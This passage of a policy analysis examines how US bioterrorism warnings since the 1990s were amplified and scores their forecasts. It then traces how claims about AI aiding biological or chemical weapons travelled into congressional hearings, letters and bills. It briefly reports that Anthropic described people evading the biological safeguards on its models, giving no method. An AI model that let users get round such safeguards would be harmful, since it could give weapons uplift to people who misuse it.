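The panel that Congress had set up under Virginia governor James Gilmore came to a similar view in its *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999). The panel avoided the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", doubted that states would give such weapons to terrorists, and thought smaller attacks more likely in the near term. It also drew the neglected lesson from Aum that biological weapons had proved so difficult that the cult put even more money into chemical ones. The *Washington Post* reduced the report to the message that terrorists with weapons of mass destruction posed a "genuine threat". Bacevich, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, called Cohen's language "lurid" and dated the administration's concern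 to when *The Cobra Event* reached the president's reading list.

Wright mainly blames the press for the doubters' lack of influence, because the major media barely reported that a debate existed. The doubters' complaint that nobody had done a proper risk assessment was also harder to convey on television than a threat illustrated with a bag of sugar. Some of the criticism, from Zilinskas, the Gilmore panel and Bacevich, came only after the 1999 budget request. Hardly any of the doubters opposed preparation as such. The GAO official who criticised the health department's list also said it would be "unconscionable" not to prepare at some level, which a busy legislator could take as agreement.

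But poor communication cannot be the whole explanation. GAO works for Congress, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas testified there in person. So did John Parachini of the Monterey Institute, whose study of past incidents found no trend toward such weapons. Many members seem to have heard the sceptical case, or could have, and voted for the money anyway.

### The case for acting early

The officials had a respectable argument. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify a large expense, and some defences, such as vaccines and trained laboratory networks, take years to build, so the work has to start before an attack. Lederberg and Flanagin pointed out that doctors can change the outcome of a biological attack far more than that of a nuclear one, so preparing for a biological attack would achieve more.

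They also had reason to distrust reassurances. The Soviet Union had run its biological weapons programme for years in breach of a treaty it had signed, and Iraq acknowledged its own programme only in 1995. In both cases, the people who assumed the worst had been closer to the truth about what states had done in secret, although Iraq's claim that it had since destroyed its weapons later proved largely accurate. Jenkins and GAO relied on the history of terrorist attacks, which is a weak guide if attackers' aims are changing, and even Hoffman saw signs that terrorism would become bloodier.

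Officials added that the money would do good even without an attack, because disease surveillance, better laboratories and stronger health departments also help against natural epidemics. Osterholm promised the Senate that none of the new capacity would be "inactive or wasted". This "dual purpose" argument made the probability of an attack seem almost irrelevant. It was stronger for better outbreak detection, which helps every year, than for a stock of smallpox vaccine, which has little use unless smallpox returns.

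Together, these are good reasons to spend something. But to decide how much to spend, and how to divide it between anthrax and truck bombs, a legislator needs at least a rough estimate of how likely a biological attack is, which is what the sceptics were asking for. The officials could fairly have answered that any estimate would be a guess, but several spoke as though an attack were almost certain.

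### Amplification or ordinary politics?

Signal value, as Kasperson and colleagues called it, explains the shift in 1995 well. The Oklahoma City bomb killed fourteen times as many people as the Tokyo attack, but bombs were a familiar danger. The release of sarin on a subway suggested that the threat had changed, which helps explain why a warning that officials had set aside for years suddenly got attention.

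The framework also fits the way the claims changed as people passed them on. People dropped the conditions and added comparisons to a bag of sugar and a hydrogen bomb, while a prestigious scientist and a medical journal made each new version more credible. Repetition made a handful of connected people look like a consensus. The warnings also had a ripple effect, because Congress voted money in response and some of it helped to produce more warnings. The 1999 funds included $1 million for a centre at Johns Hopkins University under Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox and now considered a biological attack more likely than before. Its opening conference that February drew nearly a thousand people, who watched scenarios of epidemics spreading out of control. Russo left with the message that the chances of an attack were "pretty good".

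Concern about bioterrorism rose even though experts aired their disagreements mostly in conference volumes and auditors' reports. This does not fit the framework's suggestion that open disagreement among experts raises concern.

Other steps can be explained without a theory of risk communication. Clarke's clause entered PDD-39 because he drafted the directive and nobody objected. Newspapers were not demanding it, and the *New York Times* was then more worried about what Clinton's antiterrorism bill would do to civil liberties. In 1996 Republicans who disliked Clinton's spending gave way on counterterrorism partly because an election was weeks away. The experts at the 1998 meeting confirmed the message reaching the president more than they distorted it, because Clarke had built the panel with help from people who already agreed with him. Any official who prepares a meeting could be described,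 like Clarke, as an amplification station that filters its sources.

Fear of blame was probably as important as fear of anthrax. Hoffman called it the "Prudence Bushnell factor", after the US ambassador to Kenya, who had asked for better security six months before al-Qaeda bombed her embassy. Her superiors were held responsible for doing nothing. A politician who had heard Lederberg's warning and refused the money would be in the same position after an attack, and would get no credit for the money saved if none came. This incentive applied even to legislators who fully accepted the GAO reports.

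PDD-39 and the $42.6 million law came before the wave of publicity, so public alarm can't have caused them. The health department's funds rose nearly elevenfold after the publicity, and amplification is a plausible cause of that increase. The embassy bombings and the confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections happened in the same months and could also have contributed, and the available record isn't enough to separate their effects from those of amplification.

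## How accurate were the bioterrorism warnings?

Scientists and officials warned of bioterrorism in the 1990s, and a quarter of a century later some of their predictions can be checked. Most of the predictions gave no date, so they can never be proved wrong. A few did, and whether those came true often depends on what counts as an attack.

### How to score a forecast

Weather forecasters make a new forecast every day, so they can check their calibration within months by seeing whether rain followed about 30 percent of their "30 percent" forecasts. An expert on bioterrorism may make three or four dated forecasts in a career. That is far too few to check calibration, but each forecast can still be judged by how close it came to what happened.

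The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The forecast is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

*Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²*

The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the squaring means that a confident mistake raises the score far more than a cautious one. Someone who gives an attack a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages worse than 0.25 would have scored better by saying 50 percent every time.

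A warning can be scored only if it gives a probability, a deadline and a description of the event that two readers would interpret the same way. "Not if but when" lacks a deadline and any real description. Any yearly risk above zero becomes a near certainty over a long enough period. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, an attack becomes more likely than not after 693 years, and at 1 in 10 it takes seven. The phrase is equally true in both cases, though no sensible government would spend the same amount on them. Alan Pearson found the same flaw in more elaborate work in *Bioweapons*, his 2005 review for *Issues in Science and Technology* of a book by Milton Leitenberg. Most public threat assessments, he wrote, assumed a 100 percent likelihood of attack over an unspecified period and concentrated on the worst consequences.

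John Wharton made a more testable prediction in the *Saturday Review* in 1961. He wrote that, "barring a miracle", nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) used the line as an epigraph. Because Wharton gave a date, readers could see by 1981 that he was wrong and trust him less.

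### The record up to 2000

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, tried to list every publicly known case since 1900 in which terrorists, criminals or covert state agents had allegedly used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in biological agents. W. Seth Carus worked at the National Defense University in Washington and kept revising the paper. The edition of February 2001 covers 269 cases, but the number shrinks quickly:

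- 54 involved alleged terrorists, and Carus could substantiate 27 of these.
- Of the 27, 13 were only threats or hoaxes, and six went no further than an interest in the weapons.
- Eight groups apparently acquired an agent.
- Five used one or tried to.
- One is known to have harmed people.

One of the five groups was the Rajneeshees, a religious cult that contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984, hoping to keep local people from voting in an election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo was another. A third, a British protest group called Dark Harvest, dumped soil from a wartime anthrax testing site outside a government research centre, in a form very unlikely to hurt anyone. The other two were people linked to the Mau Mau movement in Kenya, who poisoned livestock with a plant toxin, and the Polish resistance in the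 Second World War. A Polish official claimed that the resistance had killed 200 Germans with biological agents. If this unconfirmed claim is true, the resistance was the deadliest of the five, though few people would call it a terrorist group.

Most of the other cases were crimes or hoaxes. Across all types of perpetrator, 137 of the 180 confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes. Nineteen of the 27 substantiated terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, which Carus took as a sign of growing interest. In an earlier version, he had dated only three of 12 cases to that decade and drawn a different conclusion, so the trend partly depends on how thoroughly people searched for cases. He concluded that bioterrorism was a "low probability, potentially high consequence event", and rejected both the view that a catastrophe was only a matter of time and the view that the record gave no cause for concern.

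Public records can also miss secret efforts. Al-Qaeda had been trying to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan since about 1997, but the details came out only after American and allied forces occupied its sites at the end of 2001.

### The forecasts of 1998 and the anthrax letters

In January 1998 Patrick Hughes, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified that chemical and biological weapons had a "high probability of being used over the next two decades". The Heritage Foundation's *Microbes and Mass Casualties* quotes him without saying who would use them. In April, administration officials reportedly told a closed Senate hearing that there was a "high degree of likelihood" of an attack within ten years. The public learned of this testimony from Senator Carl Levin, who described it to the Associated Press, and Carus then quoted the Associated Press.

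David Franz is credited with a narrower forecast, also from 1998, that an attack in the United States would probably come within five years. Franz was an Army colonel who had just given up command of the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the military's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. *International Biological Warfare Threat in CONUS* (Franz, 1998), his written statement to the Senate that March, contains no such forecast and no date for an attack. He wrote that an attack with mass casualties would take either state sponsorship or a fairly large, well-funded and technically very competent group, but that contaminating a salad bar would be "extremely easy". He may have given the five-year forecast elsewhere, but the version credited to him doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of attack.

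In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing dry, purified anthrax spores to several US addresses. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The letters arrived within the time limits of all three forecasts, and many people concluded that the warnings had been right. According to an account of the attacks published by the National Academies, the "not if but when" predictions "came true sooner than most had expected".

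The warnings came true, but in a form they had hardly prepared anyone for. Officials had warned of cults, foreign terrorists and hostile states, and of deaths in the thousands or millions. In August 2008 the FBI announced that the anthrax attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had spent 27 years at the institute Franz had once commanded, 20 of them working with anthrax. Ivins had died the month before, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker had expert training, dangerous strains and a government laboratory. Aum and al-Qaeda had lacked at least the dangerous strains. Leitenberg pointed out that the announcement changed the picture of where the main risk lay and what an attacker could probably do.

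The forecasts' scores therefore depend on what counts as the predicted event. If "probably within five years" meant 70 percent, and the event is any biological attack in the United States that harms someone, the Brier score is 0.09, which is good. If the event is a terrorist group causing mass casualties, the score is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 a fifty-fifty forecast would get. The first reading is closer to the literal words, but the second mattered to legislators, who were voting for vaccine stockpiles and city-wide emergency plans. Franz's undated written statement holds up better than either, because he said what kind of attacker could do what kind of damage.

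### The forecasts after 2001

In January 2005 Bill Frist, the Republican leader of the Senate, called biological weapons the greatest existential threat in the world. He predicted that the world would see "another" such attack within ten years, according to a Reuters story published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn as *Manhattan project proposed to fight bio terror*. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, quoted him as predicting "an inevitable bio-terror attack" in the same period. The wording affects how the forecast is scored, because "another" refers to the anthrax letters, so a small attack in any country would count, while "inevitable" implies a probability of 1.

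By January 2015 no attack had killed even as many people as the letters did. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a toxin from castor beans, to President Barack Obama, a senator and a local judge, but nobody fell ill. Ricin is a biological agent by Carus's definition, so on the most generous reading Frist was right and scores 0, the best possible score. But the man was trying to frame a personal enemy, which makes the case a crime rather than terrorism, and Frist is very unlikely to have meant such a case when he spoke of an existential threat. On any reading that fits the rest of his speech, he scores 1, the worst possible.

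Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, had made a similar prediction at the same annual meeting in Davos. The Week's *U.S. calls bioattack inevitable* reports that he expected an attack that could kill thousands "sometime in the next few years", in Europe, America, Africa, Asia "or wherever". He was wrong if "few" means five or even ten, but his wording was vague enough for him to dispute that.

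Only one of these exercises produced numbers. In June 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, which asked security experts for the probability of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world over the next ten years. Their average answers were 40 percent for a radiological attack, 32.6 percent for a biological one, 30.5 percent for a chemical one and 29.2 percent for a nuclear one. The Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) kept the phrase "somewhere in the world" in its summary but not in its title. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) traced documents that cited the survey over the following 18 years. One document it quoted gave the same percentages as the chances of an attack "on the United States". The same document added that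 most respondents had put the nuclear risk between 10 and 50 percent, and that the top of this range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. Fox News' *Study 50 Percent Chance of WMD Attack* led with one figure for all the weapons together.

In December 2009, a writer at the weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be a gruelling year for the experts' five-year estimates to prove valid. The writer made the common mistake of treating a probability as a prediction that the event will happen. The median estimate for a radiological attack within five years was 25 percent, which leaves a 75 percent chance of no attack.

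The ten-year forecast period ended in June 2015. If none of the four attacks happened, the experts' average forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.11. A hypothetical sceptic who had given each attack a 5 percent chance would have scored 0.0025, which is far better. But in 2007 insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs, and the gas made hundreds of people ill. Counting that as the chemical attack would reverse the ranking, with the experts at 0.21 and the sceptic at 0.23. Four questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the experts' scores may depend as much on definitions as on judgement.

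The best-known forecast came in December 2008 from a commission that Congress had created, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. The commission repeated it a year later, warning that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010). The commission called this assessment unanimous, but the Arms Control Association reported that one member, Henry Sokolski, criticised the prediction.

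Much of the press dropped the condition. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism collected headlines on its website, including CNN's "Biological terror attack likely by 2013, panel says". Discover ran "Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says", although the article did mention that terrorists still lacked the necessary skills. Both headlines also contain a logical error. If the chance of any such attack was 55 percent, and the chance that it would be biological was 60 percent, then the chance of a biological attack was 0.55 × 0.60, or 33 percent, so it was more likely not to happen.

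The outcome again depends on a definition. In US criminal law almost any bomb is a "weapon of mass destruction", as Carus had noted years before, and prosecutors used that charge against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber in April 2013. By that standard the forecast came true eight months before its deadline. But in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, his Senate testimony on the report, Graham listed the weapons he meant as nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological, which excludes ordinary bombs. The United States attributed the worst chemical attack of the period, near Damascus in August 2013, to the Syrian government, so it was not terrorism in the commission's sense. The ricin letters were neither terrorism nor mass destruction. The fairest verdict is that the predicted attack did not happen. A forecast of just over 50 percent then scores just over 0.25, which is poor but not disgraceful.

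The commission's warning applied only if the world failed to act, so the absence of an attack could mean that the world had acted. But in January 2010, a year into the five-year period, the commission gave the US government a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By the commission's own assessment, at least some of the action it had called for had not been taken by then, yet no attack occurred during the period.

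### How the sceptics did

Brian Jenkins's old rule that terrorists want a large audience rather than many deaths failed on 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. He had already softened it. In a 1995 article that Wright quotes, Jenkins described the view that future terrorists would be somewhat more violent than current ones but often "barely competent", and he thought there was much to suggest that they would "stick to well-worn paths". Hijacking was a familiar method, but the number of deaths and the co-ordination were new.

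Other sceptics had relied on the same rule. *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11* (Stover, 2011), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, sorts the writers of the 1990s into pessimists and optimists. Many of the optimists argued that terrorists with political goals cared more about media attention than body counts. One of them, the political scientist Ehud Sprinzak, also argued more narrowly in 1998 that the danger of terrorists killing thousands *with unconventional weapons* was much smaller than people believed. The attacks of 2001 discredited much of his reasoning about motives but did not contradict that narrower claim.

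The sceptics' point about technical difficulty has held up much better. Leitenberg's review of the evidence found that Aum never obtained a virulent strain, and that al-Qaeda had apparently not begun laboratory work by the time its sites fell. Graham and Talent's commission accepted the intelligence agencies' view that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary", in the same report that warned of an attack within five years. Since 1900, only one person is known to have killed Americans with a biological weapon for what may have been a political purpose, and according to the FBI that person was a professional. This does not show that the work will stay difficult. Pearson objected that Leitenberg said too little about advances in biology and inferred trends from too little data. He thought Leitenberg was probably right that the likelihood of bioterrorism was low, but that it might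 be higher than Leitenberg supposed.

Sceptics also made claims that were wrong or impossible to score. In his testimony after the Tokyo attack, Leitenberg said of terrorist use of biological weapons that "no such use has ever taken place". The Oregon salad bar attack was a counterexample, and an FBI official described it in testimony to the same Senate committee. Leitenberg called the likelihood of a biological attack by terrorists "extremely low" but gave no number. In 2009 he made a prediction much like the "not if but when" warnings, writing that a mass-casualty attack by terrorists "may well happen sooner rather than later" because alarmists kept advertising the weapons.

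Raymond Zilinskas's 1999 forecast had mixed results. The large airborne attack he thought unlikely did not happen. He had also called food or water contamination "highly probable", but Leitenberg's 2009 list of significant episodes includes no case of it from the following five years.

Robert Kupperman was one of the few people on either side who publicly changed their minds. According to a survey reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, he wrote in 1977 that biological agents could cause "hundreds of thousands to several millions of casualties" in a single incident, and in 1989 that the deaths might exceed those from a large nuclear explosion. In a 1995 reply to Jenkins, he admitted that he and others had probably overstated the likelihood that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction. He did not withdraw the casualty figures and did not need to, because they estimated how much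 harm an attack could do, not how likely one was. In the same reply, he wrote that his immediate concern was mass destruction by "relatively low-tech weapons" against civilians. He thought a more innovative attack on the World Trade Center than the 1993 bombing could have killed many more people. This may be the best forecast in the debate, but it can't be given a Brier score because he gave no date or probability.

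### What a quiet quarter-century can prove

Since the anthrax letters, the United States has gone 25 years without another deadly biological attack. It is tempting to treat this as proof that the warnings were wrong. How much it proves depends on which warning one has in mind. If the risk is the same every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of a run of quiet years is

*(1 − yearly risk) ^ number of years*

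| Yearly risk | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 25 quiet years | Chance of 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.00003 |

If the yearly risk were 10 percent, 25 quiet years in a row would happen only about one time in 14. At 3 percent the chance would be close to even, and at 1 percent or 0.1 percent a quiet 25 years would be expected. A legislator who began with equal confidence in 1, 3 and 10 percent should now put about 59 percent of their confidence in the lowest figure, 35 percent in the middle one and 5 percent in the highest. They have good reason to discard the highest estimate but still can't choose between the other two. Telling a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk would take a century or more, even though the first is ten times the second.

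The dated forecasts can also be converted into yearly risks. CNN's headline forecast, that a biological attack was more likely than not within five years, implies a yearly risk of at least 13 percent. At that rate, 25 years without such an attack would have only a 3 percent chance. The average answer in Lugar's survey, 32.6 percent in ten years, implies about 4 percent a year. Twenty-five years without an attack would then have a 37 percent chance, even if one applied the experts' worldwide estimate to the United States alone. The absence of an attack is therefore strong evidence against the headline's forecast but very weak evidence against the survey's.

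The answer also depends on when the count starts. Starting just after the anthrax letters biases the estimated risk downward, and starting with the 1984 Oregon salad bar attack biases it upward. The count from 1984 gives two attacks that harmed people in 43 years, or nearly 5 percent a year. The count of attacks that killed hundreds is zero from any starting point.

The formula also assumes a constant risk, which neither side believed in. The pessimists expected better technology to raise the risk. Officials could say that the money Congress spent after 2001 had lowered it and so explains part of the lack of attacks, but a year without an attack doesn't show whether a defence worked or nobody tried. If new tools, including AI, are now making attacks easier, an estimate based on the past 25 years would not reflect the current risk.

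## How have claims about AI and weapons travelled into hearings, letters and bills?

Legislators have had to rely on reports about the technology itself to learn what AI has changed. This section follows four of those reports from their first wording to their latest: a list of toxic molecules from drug-discovery software, an hour-long classroom exercise with chatbots, a forecast that an AI company's chief executive gave the Senate in 2023, and the statement that AI systems outperform virologists on laboratory questions.

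### Forty thousand molecules

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company whose software proposes new drugs and normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, the company's scientists changed the software to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it listed 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. The scientists did not make any of the molecules, test the predictions in a laboratory or work out how the molecules could be produced, and they wrote that an attacker would still need some knowledge of chemistry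 or toxicology.

Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, took up AI and biosecurity that autumn. According to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP*, she urged the White House to be as vigilant about dual-use AI (AI with both peaceful and harmful applications) as about "physical resources such as molecules or biologics". She was in effect asking for the same vigilance about a design as about a substance, although the main limit of Urbina's experiment was that it produced only designs.

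By November 2023 the experiment was in a background report for Congress, *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2023). Todd Kuiken, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the non-partisan office that briefs members and their staff, described it in two sentences. He included the six hours, the 40,000 molecules and the known nerve agent, and he made clear that the higher toxicities were only predictions. But he did not mention that nobody had made the molecules, which a careful reader could work out but an aide in a hurry might miss. He also used this study of chemicals to introduce a report about biology.

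By June 2026, the claim had shrunk to a single clause in a letter from Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, to the White House science office about the trade in synthetic DNA and RNA. He cited the four-year-old article among "recent studies" showing that AI models "can be retrained to create molecules designed for toxicity" (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). "Create" can mean either design or make. The claim was less vivid without the number and the six hours, but Ossoff used it to support more. He wanted checks on DNA orders, whereas Urbina's software had proposed ordinary chemicals, which aren't made by ordering DNA. The other study he cited, from 2025, fitted his request far better because it was about AI-designed proteins that resemble known dangerous ones.

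### An hour with chatbots

In June 2023 Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Large language models are the systems behind chatbots. Esvelt's course had asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and suggested how someone might obtain one.

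Soice and her colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists had credibly identified pandemic agents, chatbots would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise could not support this conclusion. No comparison group worked with only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. Their conclusion is a good example of why Kasperson and colleagues put the scientist first on their list of amplification stations.

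The condition about identifying the agents was easy to lose, but the documents that reached Congress tended to leave out the whole exercise. In July 2023 Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill under which the health department would have assessed whether AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons. In a statement reproduced by Vote Smart, Eshoo said that "without appropriate safeguards" AI can be used to design lethal new biological agents or bring back the worst pathogens in history. Even with that condition, her claim went beyond the two experiments, because Urbina's software had designed chemicals and the chatbots at MIT had named pathogens but not designed any. Her bill was more cautious and asked for an assessment of the risk, as sceptics of the bioterrorism warnings had in the 1990s.

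In the summary of his 2023 report, Kuiken wrote that AI and related technologies "can lower technical and knowledge barriers" and give more people certain capabilities. The MIT exercise reached the same conclusion, but the summary leaves out its details, such as the students, the one-hour duration and the pathogens. Other people were making the same argument, so the similarity does not show that Kuiken took it from MIT. In April 2024, a congressional letter on DNA orders published by the Office of Representative Julia Brownley (2024) cited a report on AI-assisted weapon development by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

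In the MIT paper, Soice and her colleagues recommended that companies that make synthetic DNA screen every order. That recommendation lasted better than anything else in the paper. Brownley's letter, Ossoff's letter and the open letter of June 2026, which Esvelt signed, all dealt with the same measure.

### Two to three years

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that people can't find with a search engine or in a textbook. He said the AI tools of the time could supply parts of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put safeguards in place. He said this would make many more people capable of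 a large-scale attack.

This was a better forecast than "not if but when". Amodei named a capability, a period and a condition, and he separated what AI could do in 2023 from what he expected later. He did not quantify the risk or estimate how many of the newly capable people would want to attack anyone.

The period ended in July 2026 without a known large-scale biological attack involving AI. That doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which was about the ability to carry out such an attack. The forecast was also conditional, which makes it hard to score, like the commission's prediction of an attack by 2013 unless the world acted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with one of its products two months later.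 The leading companies had therefore put some safeguards in place before the period ended, and it would take experiments to find out how much their models would have helped attackers without them.

In June 2026, a month before the period in his warning ran out, Amodei signed the open letter on DNA screening. Its signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", but they gave no date and called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Amodei would probably not have signed this wording if he thought that AI had already filled in all the missing pieces. He may have become less certain, or he may have accepted a milder text so that others would sign. Either way, the warning became weaker and lost its deadline over three years in which AI systems became much more capable.

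Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard the original forecast, responded in September 2023 by proposing that an independent body license the most powerful AI models. They had begun work before Amodei testified, so he was at most one influence. Congress has not passed their proposal.

### The hearing of December 2025

The claim about virologists began with the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, published in April 2025. Researchers reported that leading AI models scored higher than expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

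Jassi Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, cited the result at a hearing on AI and biology held by a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 December 2025. In her written statement, Pannu (2025) named the test and wrote that "some" models outperformed expert virologists on it. She also wrote that models did not yet match human experts on a broad exam of academic reasoning, and that AI agents were far from being able to replace a specialist in computational biology. But top models had beaten most experts at tasks such as writing code to run laboratory robots, and the code had worked in a real laboratory.

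Pannu was just as careful about danger. She wrote that a subset of the biological information in chatbots "could potentially" help a terrorist group, and that companies trained their models to refuse such requests. She attributed some of the most worrying results from specialised biological models to "claims made by their developers and outside researchers". She also noted that current models had "significant performance limitations" and thought that only a narrow set of them needed oversight. The main exception was her explanation that uplift "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack", a definition that a quick reader could mistake for a finding.

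Members focused on other issues. Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said in her opening statement that the Trump administration had left the country less prepared than ever for a pandemic, whether from a natural virus or from "a virus created by Artificial Intelligence". This differs greatly from Pannu's account, in which scientists used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria and then made them in a laboratory. Clarke (2025) was prepared in advance, so she was not misreporting Pannu. Pallone (2025), the opening statement of the full committee's senior Democrat, began with health insurance.

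The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* has excerpts from three exchanges, all with Republicans, who held the majority. Crenshaw, who had introduced the 2023 bill with Eshoo, said the hearing had covered "all sorts of scary things" and asked how AI could be used for good. Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked which parts of a presidential order on biological research would actually stop the threats. Pannu replied that the order called on Congress to make DNA screening mandatory and that the White House had yet to release some of the promised policies, but she did not say that any part would stop the threats.

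Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about early signs of misuse and referred to the "digital to physical barrier" that a witness had described, meaning the difficulty of turning a digital design into a real organism. So at least one member had taken in the most important qualification. None of the three members asked in these excerpts how likely an attack was, but the majority chose the excerpts, and someone may have asked at another point.

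### One sentence in an open letter

The virologist claim reached a much larger audience on 4 June 2026 through an open letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter calls on legislators to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers and keep records. Amodei signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, executives of DNA companies, Nobel laureates and former security officials. The signatories included Richard Danzig, who in 1995 spoke of a gram of anthrax killing millions.

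The signatories wrote that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures", which is close to the test result. Readers can tell from the word "questions" that it was an exam, and the signatories correctly added that the virologists were working in their own fields. However, they did not name the test or keep Pannu's "some", so the sentence seems to cover AI systems in general. They admitted immediately afterwards that the evidence was mixed.

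Disagreement among signatories can lead to an open letter losing its conditions, but here it probably helped keep them in. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, could sign the same sentence as Amodei because it left open how large the present danger was.

Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, explained the next day why she had signed the letter. She wrote that AI outperforms "many" such virologists, which is more cautious than the letter. But she made a stronger claim about what users gain, changing laboratory "procedures" to "skills" and adding that AI was sharing lessons that used to take researchers years in a laboratory to learn.

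Reporters also changed the claim in both directions:

- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, wrote for *Fortune* under a headline in which the executives warn that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". The signatories had written about a possible erosion of knowledge barriers, and nothing about making a weapon being easy.
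- The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* repeated the comparison accurately beneath a headline that the letter does not support, since the experts' test had no amateurs in it. It also promoted one signatory, Martin Hellman, to Nobel laureate. He holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.
- Quartz (2026) weakened "outperform" to "match", and attributed the comparison to the letter as a claim.
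- Williams (2026), in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, linked to the *Fortune* article and has a similar headline. In the text, language models help people perform biological *tasks* at a level "approaching" that of experienced scientists. Williams had turned exam questions into work and, in the same sentence, demoted the AI from better than the experts to nearly as good. He also told readers that opinions differed on how fast the danger was growing.

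Headlines account for the worst of the amplification, and reporters seldom write their own. But a headline may be all that a legislator sees.

Ossoff wrote his letter twenty days after the open letter appeared. He quoted the sentence about knowledge barriers exactly, including the words "real possibility", but left out the virologists and the mixed evidence. His readers learn that the heads of four AI companies see a danger, but not that the same people thought the evidence unsettled. He then added that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid". AI can design a DNA sequence, but a company or laboratory still has to make the molecule. Ossoff also confused designing with making when he used Urbina's study.

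The first version of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a short brief dated 16 July, quotes the letter's request for mandatory screening but does not mention virologists. It also quotes Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, as saying she was "not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea". An aide who relied on this brief alone would miss the evidence about virologists, which was the signatories' best evidence that AI had changed anything.

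When the Congressional Research Service updated the brief on 16 November, its analysts removed Doudna's remark and added Anthropic's September report about people who had evaded the biological safeguards on its models. They kept the two caveats that matter most for a threat assessment: these people were "working scientists", and Anthropic did not "assert that they intended harm". The brief still did not mention the virologist claim. Its opening was slightly firmer than in July, with "these potential capabilities" changed to "these capabilities".

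### What the bills and rules took from the claims

The bills in Congress in 2025 and 2026 contain the concern in general terms. CRS lists these among others:
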